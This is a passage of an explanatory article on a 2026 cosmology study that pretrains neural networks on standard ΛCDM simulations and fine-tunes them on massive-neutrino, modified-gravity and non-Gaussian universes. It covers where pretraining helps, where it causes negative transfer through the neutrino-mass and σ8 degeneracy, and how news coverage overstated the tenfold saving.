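# Must AI unlearn standard cosmology to find new physics? The June 2026 JCAP study and the cost of its remedies

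## What problem was the study trying to solve?

In transfer learning, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) trains on one task, then reuses what it learned on a related task with fewer examples. This is useful in cosmology because researchers have many simulated universes that follow the standard theory and far fewer that follow anything else, since most other physics takes more computing to simulate. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, tested whether a network could train on standard universes first and then learn the new physics from a small number of the more demanding simulations. It mostly could, reducing the number of those simulations needed by up to about a factor of ten. In one case, though, a network trained first on standard universes was worse at estimating the mass of neutrinos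 than a network that skipped that step.

The four authors are Veena Krishnaraj, Adrian Bayer, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior, all of Princeton University. Krishnaraj is an undergraduate, according to ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old* (2026), and Bayer is also at the Flatiron Institute in New York. They posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025 for a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* (JCAP) published it in June 2026, and a press release on June 10 led to a round of news stories. The journal version adds at least one check that is not in the preprint, a test without the small-scale data, which ScienceBlog describes.

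Its headline describes the AI as forgetting old physics. The paper instead uses "unlearn" for what the second round of training has to do to the network's earlier associations, not for a procedure the researchers ran.

### Five numbers that describe a universe

The standard model of cosmology is called ΛCDM. The Greek letter Λ (lambda) stands for the cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that keeps the same density as space expands and makes the expansion speed up. CDM stands for cold dark matter, which gives off no light and moves slowly enough to clump under its own gravity. According to the model, the early universe was almost smooth, with slight variations in density, and over the next 13.8 billion years gravity pulled the denser regions together into galaxies and galaxy clusters.

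Standard cosmology does not fix how much matter there is or how fast space expands, so cosmologists have to measure both. Krishnaraj and colleagues varied five such quantities, using Quijote, a public collection of simulated universes.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the ΛCDM simulations | Quijote's reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | All matter, dark and ordinary, as a share of the universe's total energy density | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.3175 |
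| Ωb | Ordinary matter (atoms), as a share of the same total | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.049 |
| h | Today's expansion rate, in units of 100 kilometers per second per megaparsec | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.6711 |
| ns | The balance between large and small ripples in the early universe; at 1 neither is favored, below 1 the large ones are slightly stronger | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.9624 |
| σ8 | How strongly matter clumps on scales of about 8 megaparsecs divided by h | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.834 |

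A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years. The ranges are much wider than current measurements allow, so many of the universes given to the network are already ruled out. The other assumptions are standard: neutrinos have no mass, gravity follows general relativity, and dark energy is constant.

### The physics that ΛCDM leaves out

ΛCDM fits the observations very well, and almost everyone expects it to be incomplete anyway. The study covers three ways of extending it.

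The least exotic is to give neutrinos their mass. Neutrinos are very light particles that come in three kinds and hardly interact with anything. Laboratory experiments have established that they have mass, but not how much. Cosmologists try to measure the summed mass of the three kinds, Mν, through its effect on cosmic structure. The study's simulations use values of Mν from 0.01 to 1 electronvolt (eV), while an electron has a mass of 511,000 eV. Particles as light as neutrinos move fast, so they stream out of small clumps of matter instead of settling in them, which makes the universe less lumpy on small scales. A lower σ8 also makes the universe less lumpy, and that resemblance is the underlying cause of the study's one bad result.

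Modified gravity changes the law that makes matter clump. Einstein's theory follows from a formula called the action, whose main ingredient is R, a measure of how strongly spacetime curves. In f(R) gravity, physicists replace R with R + f(R), where f is some chosen function. The extra term introduces a new field, which in effect adds another force between masses. The Quijote simulations use a version that Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki proposed in 2007. One number, fR0, sets how far gravity departs from Einstein's theory, and it ranges in the simulations from 0 (ordinary gravity) to −0.0003.

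The last extension, primordial non-Gaussianity, concerns the ripples that everything grew from. In the simplest accounts of the early universe they were Gaussian, meaning that they were random in the way that static on a radio is random, with no connection between one wave and another. The parameter fNL measures how far the ripples depart from that. In the *local* type, one starts from a Gaussian field φ and adds a little of its square:

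Φ = φ + fNL (φ² − ⟨φ²⟩)

Here Φ is the gravitational potential in the early universe and ⟨φ²⟩ is the average of φ². Squaring φ makes the strength of the small ripples depend on the large ripples they sit on. The *equilateral* type instead links sets of three waves with about the same wavelength. Cosmologists distinguish the types because different theories of the universe's first instants predict different ones.

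News stories tend to add evolving dark energy to this list. *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (Tech Times, 2026) and *AI Learned How the Universe Works* (Lee, 2026) both include it when describing what cosmologists are looking for. The preprint does not test it. The neutrino simulations do vary the behavior of dark energy, but a single snapshot of the matter carries almost no information about it, and the authors stopped trying to estimate it after early trials in which the network learned nothing useful.

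### How a network reads parameters off a simulation

On very large scales, cosmologists can calculate what a given set of parameters predicts. On smaller scales, gravity has made the distribution of matter too complex for that, so they have to simulate it. An N-body simulation represents matter as particles in a box and computes, step by step, how gravity moves them. Each of the study's ΛCDM runs follows 512³ particles, about 134 million, in a cube with sides of 1,000/h megaparsecs, starting when the universe was roughly 12 million years old. The simulation produces a box of clumps, filaments and empty regions, and cosmologists know exactly which parameters they used to create it.

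Simulation-based inference trains a neural network to estimate cosmological parameters from a short list of numbers that summarizes a universe. To make the training data, researchers pick thousands of parameter combinations, simulate a universe for each, and reduce each universe to such a list. Because the true parameters are known, a training program can compute the error in the network's estimates and adjust the weights to reduce it, repeating this over the whole set many times. Researchers then test the network on simulations they held back. The end goal is to give the network a list computed from the real sky, which this study does not do.

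The full version of the method returns a probability for every possible value of each parameter. Krishnaraj and colleagues used a simpler network that gives one best estimate per parameter, and they call the full version a natural next step.

The short list of numbers is usually the power spectrum. Computing it starts with the density contrast at each point in the box, δ = ρ/ρ̄ − 1, where ρ is the density there and ρ̄ is the average density. Any map of δ is a sum of waves of different lengths. The power spectrum P(k) gives the average squared amplitude of the waves at each wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, so a high k means a small scale. The network in the study takes in 79 values of P(k), at wavenumbers from k = 0.0089 to k = 0.5 h per megaparsec, or wavelengths from about 700 down to about 13 megaparsecs divided by h.

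This discards a lot of information, because P(k) records how strong the waves are but not how they line up to form filaments and clusters. According to *The Quijote Simulations* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Hahn and colleagues, 2019), the power spectrum completely describes a Gaussian density field, so little is lost on large scales, where the universe is close to Gaussian. On small scales the density field today is far from Gaussian, and nobody knows which summary, or set of summaries, would extract the most information.

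The marked power spectrum is meant to recover some of the information that P(k) misses. Before computing it, researchers multiply the density at each point by a weight, the "mark," which depends on how dense the surroundings are. Weights that favor emptier regions help detect neutrinos, because neutrinos make up a larger share of the matter there. Earlier work had shown that the marked spectrum constrains Mν much more tightly than the ordinary one. Krishnaraj and colleagues therefore ran the neutrino case with both, to see whether the amount of information in the input affects how well transfer works. It does, and the trouble appears with the more informative marked spectrum.

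The score for all of this is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between estimate and truth over N test simulations:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (estimate − true value)²

A lower mean squared error (MSE) is better. The study rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, which makes the scores comparable. If the true values are spread evenly over that range, a network that ignores its input and always answers 0.5 has an MSE of 1/12, or about 0.083. An MSE near that figure means the network has learned almost nothing about the parameter. At an MSE of 0.04, the typical error is 0.2 of the range, or about 0.2 eV for neutrino mass.

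When several different universes would produce the same spectrum, the average of their parameter values has the lowest expected error. A network trained to minimize this score therefore does best with an estimate somewhere between the cases it cannot distinguish.

### Why new physics needs its own simulations

A network trained only on ΛCDM has no output for neutrino mass, and its training data include no universes in which that mass varies. Teaching it about neutrino mass requires simulations with neutrinos, which take more computation. Quijote's standard neutrino runs add a second set of 512³ particles to the dark matter, doubling the number to track. The neutrino particles also start with large random velocities, and Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues note that many of them cross the whole box several times, which smears out the neutrinos' own small-scale clumping and leaves noise in its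 place. The modified-gravity runs need a different version of the simulation code and also include neutrinos. Primordial non-Gaussianity changes only the initial density fluctuations, so a single run should take about as much computation as a ΛCDM run.

Training a network takes many simulations because the network needs examples spread over the whole range of every parameter. Each new theory adds at least one more parameter and requires a fresh set. The first release of Quijote contained 44,100 simulations and took more than 35 million hours of processor time, even at a fairly coarse resolution. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues say that a finer resolution was not feasible for a suite of that size. The collection has since grown to more than 82,000 simulations, according to the Quijote website.

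Simulation collections have grown unevenly. In one of the largest in the field, Krishnaraj and colleagues had access to 32,768 simulations for ΛCDM, but only 2,000 for massive neutrinos, 2,048 for modified gravity, and 1,000 for each type of non-Gaussianity.

A new generation of surveys, including those by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, the Euclid space telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, is mapping the universe, partly to search for physics beyond ΛCDM. Researchers need precise simulations to compare with the surveys' precise data. Bayer told Lee he wanted methods that work "without requiring huge new simulation suites for every scenario."

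### The head start, and how it can backfire

Researchers usually train a network on massive neutrinos from scratch. Its weights start at random values, and it has to learn everything about cosmic structure from about 2,000 neutrino simulations. Much of what it learns has little to do with neutrinos, such as how the amount of matter shapes the spectrum, and it could have learned this from ΛCDM simulations, which take less computing time.

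Krishnaraj and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the network learns to estimate the five standard parameters from ΛCDM simulations. In the second, *fine-tuning*, it starts with the pretrained weights and trains on a smaller set of beyond-ΛCDM simulations, now estimating the new parameter as well. According to ScienceBlog, Bayer compares this to reading a basic book on a subject before a really complicated one. Large language models are trained similarly, first at length on general text and then more briefly on particular tasks. The researchers borrow a term from that field to ask whether ΛCDM can serve as a foundation model for the physics beyond it.

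Cosmologists had already used transfer learning on an easier problem. Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, pretrained networks on simulations that contain only dark matter, then fine-tuned them on simulations that also follow gas and take much more computation. They needed 8 to 15 times fewer of the gas simulations as a result. The problem was easier because the dark-matter simulations are less accurate versions of the gas simulations. Both describe the same universe, and each parameter means the same thing in both. A ΛCDM simulation accurately describes a different universe from one with massive neutrinos, so some of what a network learns from it may be wrong when applied to the new one.

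When that happens, the result can be *negative transfer*, in which a pretrained network does worse at the new task than one trained from scratch on the same data. In ScienceBlog's version of the textbook comparison, someone who has read an introductory medical text meets a rare disease with the symptoms of a common one, and their training leads them toward the wrong diagnosis.

Krishnaraj and colleagues thought transfer could fail in two cases. The new physics might be unlike anything in the pretraining data, so the old features would be useless. Or the new parameter might change the data in nearly the same way as an old one, which physicists call a degeneracy. A related problem occurs in linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. *Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (2026) examines cases where the new data cannot determine all the regression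 coefficients. Borrowing from the old task can supply the missing information, but it can also make the errors in the coefficients larger.

A pretrained network shows negative transfer if its estimates are worse than those of a network trained from scratch, even if they are still decent. Negative transfer can also affect one parameter and not the others. A network in this study estimates about six parameters at once, so its total error can fall while its error rises on neutrino mass, the one parameter the new simulations were meant to train it to estimate.

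## How did the test work, and where did pretraining help or hurt?

In each of five tests, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave a pretrained network and a network trained from scratch the same held-out universes and compared their errors. Two tests concern massive neutrinos, one with the ordinary power spectrum as input and one with the marked power spectrum. The other three use the ordinary spectrum and cover modified gravity and the equilateral and local types of primordial non-Gaussianity. The results here come from the October 2025 preprint, which graphs both the total error and the error on each parameter.

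Pretraining lowered the total error in four of the five comparisons. It helped much less with the parameters that describe the new physics. With the marked spectrum, it made neutrino mass estimates worse when neutrino simulations were scarce.

### The simulations in each test

The researchers used 70 percent of each collection of simulations for training, 15 percent to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep (validation), and the last 15 percent for the final test. For massive neutrinos, this left 1,400 simulations for training and 300 for testing.

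| New physics | Simulations | Left for training | New parameters | The five standard parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive neutrinos | 2,000 | 1,400 | Mν | All vary, Ωb over a narrower range (0.03 to 0.07) |
| Modified gravity | 2,048 | about 1,430 | fR0 and Mν | All vary |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL, from −600 to 600 | Ωb fixed, the other four vary |
| Local non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL, from −300 to 300 | All fixed |

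The ΛCDM collection is far larger. Its training share comes to about 22,900 simulations, and the largest pretraining set used 22,000 of them.

Each beyond-ΛCDM set follows a Latin hypercube, which spreads a limited number of points evenly through a space with many dimensions. For 2,000 simulations, each parameter's range is divided into 2,000 equal slices, with one simulation in each slice. A network trained on the set therefore sees examples from the whole range of every parameter, though any two simulations differ in all their parameters at once.

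Unlike the other sets, the local non-Gaussianity set fixes the standard parameters at Quijote's reference values, so its simulations differ only in fNL and in their random starting ripples. The researchers included it to see what happens when the standard parameters vary widely in pretraining but not at all in fine-tuning.

The extra force in modified gravity makes matter clump more, so σ8 can be defined in two ways. One value includes the effect of that force, and the other is what the same universe's ingredients would have produced under Einstein's theory. The researchers trained the network to estimate the second, because that is what σ8 means in the ΛCDM simulations. Keeping the same definition from one stage to the next gives pretraining a better chance of helping.

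The study did not test evolving dark energy, although Particle.news' *Transfer Learning Cuts Simulation Costs, Risks Masking New Physics* lists it as one of the models used for fine-tuning. The neutrino simulations vary w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, between −1.3 and −0.7. But the final networks have no output for w, because including one in the early trials seemed only to make the network worse at everything else.

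### How the network trains in two stages

The network is small and fully connected, the oldest and simplest kind. It takes in the 79 values of the power spectrum and passes them through up to three hidden layers, each with between 4 and 500 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on unchanged; if it is negative, the neuron first reduces it to a fifth of its size. Without a nonlinear step like this, three layers could compute only what a single layer can.

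The last layer has one output per parameter. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps each output x to a value between 0 and 1 to match the rescaled parameters.

At its largest allowed size, such a network has roughly 540,000 weights, hundreds of times the number of neutrino simulations available to train it. A network that starts from random values can easily fit the quirks of a small training set and then do badly on new universes, so starting from sensible values should help.

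A network with one output for each of the five standard parameters has nowhere to put an estimate of neutrino mass, so the researchers gave it six outputs from the start. During pretraining the sixth is a *dummy node*: the network produces a number there, and the training program ignores it. The error that the program tries to reduce covers only the standard parameters:

Pretraining error = (error on Ωm)² + (error on Ωb)² + (error on h)² + (error on ns)² + (error on σ8)²

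In fine-tuning, the researchers assign the dummy node to neutrino mass and add its error to the score:

Fine-tuning error = the same five terms + (error on Mν)²

In both stages, the program averages the error over the training simulations. The modified gravity test adds two parameters, fR0 and Mν, so its network needs two dummy nodes.

The pretraining score doesn't depend on the dummy node, so the network learns nothing about neutrinos there. Most of what carries over to the second stage is in the hidden layers, which have already learned to turn 79 numbers into features that reveal the standard parameters. Krishnaraj and colleagues describe the dummy nodes as extra capacity for fine-tuning and cite earlier work in which such spare units made transfer easier. They also tried two designs without dummy nodes, and both did worse.

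Fine-tuning changes the weights in smaller steps than pretraining does. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The researchers searched for a good rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ in pretraining and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ in fine-tuning, so the highest rate allowed in fine-tuning was a hundredth of the highest allowed in pretraining. Small steps keep the network near its starting point, which helps if the starting point is good but hurts if part of it is wrong for the new physics.

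Optuna, an automatic search program, chose the other settings over 100 trials. These included the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons switched off at random during training to discourage memorizing. Training stopped when the validation error had not improved by more than a millionth in 50 passes through the data, or after 1,000 passes at the latest. The researchers took the median error of the ten best networks as their result, which keeps one lucky run from skewing the comparison.

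The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on subsets of the new simulations, from fewer than 100 up to the full training share, and kept the validation and test sets the same size. Plotting error against the number of simulations gives one curve for pretrained networks and another for networks trained from scratch. The claim that pretraining needs "ten times fewer simulations" is based on a horizontal comparison of the curves, which shows how many simulations each network needs to reach the same error.

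### How well the networks estimated the new physics

A useful baseline for the errors on the new parameters is a network that always predicts the midpoint of the range. Its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is the range divided by √12. The approximate comparison below uses the lowest errors in the paper's graphs, with or without pretraining.

| Test | New parameter | Typical error from always answering the midpoint | Lowest typical error of any network | Effect of pretraining on this parameter |
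|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos, ordinary spectrum | Mν | 0.29 eV | 0.25 eV | Little or none |
| Neutrinos, marked spectrum | Mν | 0.29 eV | 0.19 eV | Worse with few simulations |
| Modified gravity | Mν | 0.29 eV | 0.26 eV | Almost none |
| Modified gravity | fR0 | 0.000087 | 0.000081 | Almost none |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | fNL | 346 | 300 | Better |
| Local non-Gaussianity | fNL | 173 | 39 | Almost none |

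Most of these networks barely learned the new physics. With the ordinary power spectrum, even the best of them reduced the error on neutrino mass by only about a tenth compared with the midpoint answer, and the error on fR0 by less. Pretraining could not have improved these results much, because it cannot supply information that the input lacks.

### Massive neutrinos

With the ordinary power spectrum, the pretrained network had a lower total error than the network trained from scratch at every training set size. It reached a given total error with almost ten times fewer neutrino simulations, which is the reduction Krishnaraj and colleagues cite.

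The graphs for single parameters show smaller gains. When neutrino simulations were extremely scarce, pretraining modestly improved the estimates of some standard parameters but brought little or no benefit for σ8 and Mν. With larger training sets, the two networks did about equally well.

Networks that used the marked spectrum cut the typical error on neutrino mass to about 0.19 eV. This is also the test where pretraining hurt accuracy. When neutrino simulations were few, the pretrained network estimated both Mν and σ8 noticeably worse than the network that had never trained on ΛCDM. The gap was largest with the smallest training sets, and the researchers looked for the cause in a network fine-tuned on just 50 neutrino simulations. They attribute the worse estimates to the two parameters' similar effects on small-scale clumping.

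The paper gives two slightly different accounts of the total error in this test. The main text says pretraining "always outperforms" training from scratch with either spectrum, but the appendix says pretraining with the marked spectrum brings no significant advantage at any number of simulations. Both can be true if the advantage is real but small. Either way, the near-tenfold saving applies only to the ordinary spectrum.

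Pretraining did harm with the marked spectrum when neutrino simulations were scarce. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure neutrino mass, because the marked spectrum is the better tool for that and the scarcity of simulations is the reason to use transfer learning.

### Modified gravity

The modified gravity simulations vary neutrino mass as well as the strength of gravity, so the network must estimate seven parameters from the same 79 numbers. Pretraining again lowered the total error substantially, especially with few simulations.

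The improvement was limited to the standard parameters other than σ8. For σ8 and the new-physics parameters, fR0 and Mν, the errors were nearly identical with and without pretraining. Krishnaraj and colleagues suspect that these three parameters have overlapping effects on the power spectrum, which would make them hard to tell apart whether or not the network is pretrained.

But pretraining did no harm here, even though the neutrinos had mass. The researchers take this as support for their account of the marked-spectrum failure. If massive neutrinos were enough to mislead a pretrained network, they should have misled this one too. The ordinary power spectrum contains so little information about Mν that the associations the network learned in pretraining are left mostly undisturbed.

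The study did not try the marked spectrum, or any other more informative summary, on modified gravity, so this result does not show that transfer works safely for modified gravity in general. A summary that revealed fR0 clearly might also reveal any confusion between fR0 and the standard parameters.

### Primordial non-Gaussianity

Pretraining worked best on equilateral non-Gaussianity, the only test in which it improved the estimate of a new-physics parameter. The pretrained network consistently did better on every parameter except σ8 and Ωb, where the two networks were about even. The Ωb comparison means little because Ωb has the same value in all of these simulations.

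The researchers' explanation is that equilateral fNL has little effect on how most of the standard parameters shape the spectrum, so what the network learned from ΛCDM stays valid. But they suspect some overlap between fNL and σ8, which may have limited the gains.

Pretraining improved the networks' estimates of fNL, but the estimates were still very poor. The fNL values in these simulations run from −600 to 600, and the best networks had a typical error of about 300. Always guessing the midpoint, without using the spectrum, would give a typical error of 346, and some of the plotted errors are higher.

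Local non-Gaussianity gave the opposite result. The networks estimated fNL well, with typical errors as low as 39 on a range of 600, and pretraining made no difference. Both results arise because the five standard parameters are fixed. Only fNL varies between simulations, so the network can treat any systematic change in the spectrum as a change in fNL. A network trained from scratch can learn the five constant values from a handful of examples, so already being able to tell ΛCDM universes apart doesn't help.

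The figure of 39 is not a reliable guide to real data, where nobody knows the standard parameters exactly. The paper attributes the lack of benefit to how the simulations were set up. It does not include the obvious follow-up, a local set in which the standard parameters vary, so it is still unknown whether pretraining would help with this kind of non-Gaussianity.

### Two thousand pretraining simulations or 22,000

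Most of the results use 22,000 ΛCDM simulations for pretraining, but the researchers also tried 2,000, and in the appendix 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. For modified gravity and equilateral non-Gaussianity, pretraining on 2,000 simulations lowered the total error below that of a network trained from scratch, and using 22,000 lowered it further. The local test was again the exception, with no real benefit from pretraining of any size.

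So the method does not require one of the largest simulation collections in the field. A group with 2,000 ΛCDM simulations, about as many as Quijote has for massive neutrinos, could expect some of the benefit. But the headline result, a near-tenfold saving in the neutrino test, came from networks pretrained on 22,000 simulations. The value of an extra 20,000 ΛCDM runs depends on how much computing time they take and whether they already exist.

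### What the tenfold saving measures

Total error is the sum of the errors on all the parameters, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. A parameter therefore affects the total according to how badly the networks estimate it and how much room there is to improve, whether or not anyone is interested in it. The approximate contributions in the neutrino test with the ordinary spectrum, across networks with and without pretraining, are these:

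| Parameter | Highest error in the graph | Lowest error in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| ns | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| h | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Ωb | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mν | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Ωm | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| σ8 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Neutrino mass contributes the most to the total error, but its contribution hardly changes. About 70 percent of the difference between the highest and lowest total errors comes from ns, h and Ωb, which are all parameters of standard cosmology. σ8 contributes so little that its error could double without noticeably changing the total.

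The total can improve in the marked-spectrum test even when σ8 and Mν get worse, because better estimates of the other four parameters outweigh the losses. For the same reason, the near-tenfold saving in neutrino simulations with the ordinary spectrum applies mainly to estimating standard parameters in universes where neutrinos have mass.

Pretraining is still useful for the standard parameters, which cosmologists need whatever new physics they are looking for. A network that had to relearn them from neutrino simulations would waste data that takes a lot of computing to produce. But a researcher who wants to measure neutrino mass should not expect to need only a tenth of the simulations. For that parameter, the preprint shows that pretraining saves almost no simulations with the ordinary spectrum. With the marked spectrum and few simulations, the pretrained network would need more neutrino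 runs than one without pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

The tenfold figure can also make the improvement in accuracy sound larger than it was. Total error falls slowly as simulations are added, dropping by less than half across the whole graph, from fewer than 100 neutrino simulations to 1,400. A modest reduction in error is therefore equivalent to a large increase in simulations. This is why the researchers can report, for the same networks, both modest gains on single parameters and an almost tenfold reduction in the simulations needed.

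Several news stories described the saving as larger or more general than this. The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026) reports that the strategy cuts the number of computationally demanding simulations by "more than a factor of ten," without mentioning that this applies only in some cases. Particle.news also says "more than" but includes that qualification. The preprint reports a saving of "up to an order of magnitude" for the study as a whole and "almost" that for the neutrino test, so any larger factor would have to come from results added for the journal version.

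Tech Times correctly reports a nearly tenfold saving, but its example is not in the preprint. It says a pretrained network with a few hundred beyond-ΛCDM simulations matched one trained from scratch on several thousand. No network in the study trained on that many beyond-ΛCDM simulations. The largest set, for modified gravity, leaves about 1,430 for training. At the top of the neutrino range, a nearly tenfold saving would mean that a pretrained network needs somewhat more than 140 simulations to match the total error of a network trained on 1,400.

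## Why does the network confuse neutrino mass with the strength of clustering?

With the marked spectrum as input and few neutrino simulations to train on, the pretrained network did worse than one trained from scratch at estimating neutrino mass (Mν) and the strength of clustering (σ8). Heavier neutrinos and a lower σ8 both mean less small-scale structure. Neutrinos had no mass in the pretraining simulations, so pretraining never required the network to distinguish the two effects.

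### How neutrinos smooth out small structures

Although neutrinos stream out of small clumps, over large enough distances they do gather along with the dark matter. Physicists call the dividing line the free-streaming scale. Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak (2021), in *Beware of Fake νs*, write the density contrast of all matter as a weighted average:

δ(all matter) = (1 − fν) × δ(cold matter) + fν × δ(neutrinos)

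Here fν is the neutrinos' share of all matter, and cold matter means dark matter plus atoms. On small scales the neutrinos are spread almost evenly, so their term is close to zero and the total contrast shrinks by the factor 1 − fν. Power goes as the square of the contrast, so this alone removes a fraction of about 2fν. The greater loss comes from slower growth. Neutrinos add to the density that governs how fast space expands, but they don't add to the pull of a small clump, so small clumps grow more slowly for billions of years. Cosmologists' standard estimate puts the two effects together:

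fractional loss of small-scale power ≈ 8 × fν

Neutrinos with a summed mass of 0.1 eV remove about 6 percent of the small-scale power. *Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids* (Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2021) gives the neutrinos' share of the universe's total energy density in the Quijote simulations as Mν/(93.14 h²), which is 0.0024 for this mass and Quijote's reference value of h. Dividing by Ωm, 0.3175, gives fν = 0.0075, and the fraction of power lost is about eight times that, or 0.06.

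Lowering σ8 by 3 percent has nearly the same effect there. σ8 measures the size of the density contrast, and power is proportional to its square, so the power falls to 0.97², or about 94 percent, of its original value.

The factor of 8 is an approximation for light neutrinos. Agarwal and Feldman simulated the loss directly in *The effect of massive neutrinos on the matter power spectrum* (2010). For a summed mass of 0.05 eV, they found a loss of 3.5 percent, compared with 3 percent from the rule, though at slightly smaller scales than the network's input covers. For 1.9 eV, they found 90 percent, while the rule gives more than 100 percent, which is impossible. The rule is already rough at 1 eV, where it gives 60 percent. That mass is the top of the range in Krishnaraj's neutrino simulations and far above current limits.

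Mν and σ8 have only partly similar effects on clustering. To a first approximation, a lower σ8 reduces power by the same fraction on every scale, while neutrinos reduce it mainly on small scales. *Neutrino footprint in Large Scale Structure* (2016) describes a further change of up to 1 percent that neutrinos make to the power spectrum on large scales. In principle, a network can therefore separate Mν from σ8 by comparing large scales with small ones.

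Large scales are noisy. A box with sides of 1,000/h megaparsecs has room for only about 25 waves at the longest wavelength in the network's input, and about 80,000 at the shortest. If the waves were independent, chance alone would shift the measured power by about 28 percent at the longest wavelength and 0.5 percent at the shortest. Gravity links the small-scale waves, which makes the real scatter there larger. Small scales are still much better for measuring σ8 if nothing else affects them, and in the ΛCDM simulations neutrinos don't affect them.

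### Which σ8 the simulations use

The 6 percent figure comes from comparing universes that began with equally strong ripples, meaning the same primordial amplitude. Cosmologists often present the neutrino effect this way, as Lesgourgues (2026) does in *Constraints on neutrino mass in light of cosmological tensions*.

Quijote instead appears to use σ8 as a measure of clumping today, after neutrinos have damped the growth of structure. Bayer and colleagues list a series of its simulations in which Mν rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV while σ8 stays at 0.834. Because heavier neutrinos cause more damping, those runs must start with stronger ripples to reach the same σ8. The study's 2,000 neutrino simulations vary σ8 and Mν separately and presumably follow the same convention.

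This makes the effects of Mν and σ8 less alike, because at a fixed σ8, heavier neutrinos mostly change the shape of the spectrum, with somewhat more power on large scales and somewhat less on the smallest. Bayer and colleagues, using Quijote's own parameters, still find the familiar degeneracy between the two in the ordinary power spectrum. The 3 percent comparison is the easiest way to see why the two parameters are hard to separate, but it overstates the problem in these simulations.

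The convention may also help explain why the ordinary spectrum caused no trouble. That spectrum is close to a direct measurement of how much matter clumps today, which σ8 summarizes, so what the network learned about σ8 from ΛCDM should stay roughly right when neutrinos have mass. The marked spectrum has no such simple relation to σ8.

### Why the more informative spectrum caused the trouble

Krishnaraj and colleagues point instead to how little the ordinary spectrum reveals about neutrino mass. The marked spectrum reveals far more.

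Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos*, tried 125 versions of the mark on Quijote simulations. Their mark multiplies the density at each point by

m = [(1 + δs) / (1 + δs + δR)]ᵖ

where δR is the density contrast averaged over a sphere of radius R around the point, and δs and p are adjustable. The best version for neutrinos had R = 10 megaparsecs divided by h, p = 2 and δs = 0.25. A region of average density then gets a weight of 1. A region 80 percent emptier than average gets a weight of about 7.7, and one with five times the average density gets about 0.06. The weighting therefore emphasizes voids, the large, nearly empty regions of the universe.

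Massara and colleagues then calculated the smallest error each spectrum allows on each parameter, based on how sharply the spectrum responds to that parameter and how much it varies between simulations. These errors are for a single simulation box, with spectra that include all matter, neutrinos among it.

| Parameter | Smallest error, ordinary spectrum | Smallest error, marked spectrum |
|---|---|---|
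| Mν | 0.83 eV | 0.017 eV |
| σ8 | 0.013 | 0.0019 |
| Ωm | 0.094 | 0.013 |

The ordinary spectrum's error on Mν is nearly as wide as the study's whole range, 0.01 to 1 eV. A network fine-tuned on it can learn little beyond predicting values near the middle of that range, and the training doesn't push it to stop using small-scale features for σ8. In the marked spectrum, the same features are valuable for estimating Mν, so fine-tuning pushes the network to reassign them from σ8 to Mν.

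Degeneracy alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the pretrained network went wrong on the marked spectrum, which separates Mν from σ8 much better than the ordinary one does. The data contain enough information to tell the parameters apart, but a network with 50 examples hasn't learned how, and one that starts with the wrong associations has more to change. Negative transfer here seems to need both an overlap between old and new physics and a summary sensitive enough for the overlap to matter.

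Even the best networks in the study had a typical error on Mν of about 0.19 eV, far above the theoretical limit of 0.017 eV. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the limit is calculated for a universe close to Quijote's reference values with w fixed, while the networks had to cover wide ranges of every parameter, including w. Still, the gap leaves a lot of room for better training.

How hard it is to distinguish the effects of Mν and σ8 also depends on what cosmologists measure. Bayer and colleagues combined the ordinary power spectrum with counts of voids and of halos, the dense clumps in which galaxies form, each sorted by size. Each measurement alone leaves an error on Mν of at least 0.77 eV, but combining them reduces it to 0.018 eV because Mν trades off against σ8 differently in each. The marked spectrum provides some of the same benefit without the need to identify individual voids.

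Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak tested where this extra information comes from. They ran one simulation with neutrinos of 0.15 eV and a "fake" one without neutrinos. Both started from the same random pattern of ripples, and they adjusted the starting power so that the simple theory for large scales predicted the same power spectrum today in both. Any difference between the final results would then come from how neutrinos affect the later, more complicated stages of gravitational collapse.

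The power spectra of the cold matter agreed to within about 0.1 percent down to scales half the size of the smallest in Krishnaraj's input, and so did its marked spectra, apart from small deviations. The marked spectra differed on every scale only when Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak matched and compared the full three-dimensional distribution of all matter, including neutrinos. No current survey can observe that distribution. Galaxies trace the cold matter, and gravitational lensing, the bending of light by mass, measures total matter only in projection.

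The failure appeared with a summary that is more sensitive to neutrinos than anything astronomers can compute from today's surveys. Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that transfer might be easier with galaxy clustering and lensing, because these contain less information about Mν.

### Which inputs the network relied on

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Krishnaraj and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. For any one universe,

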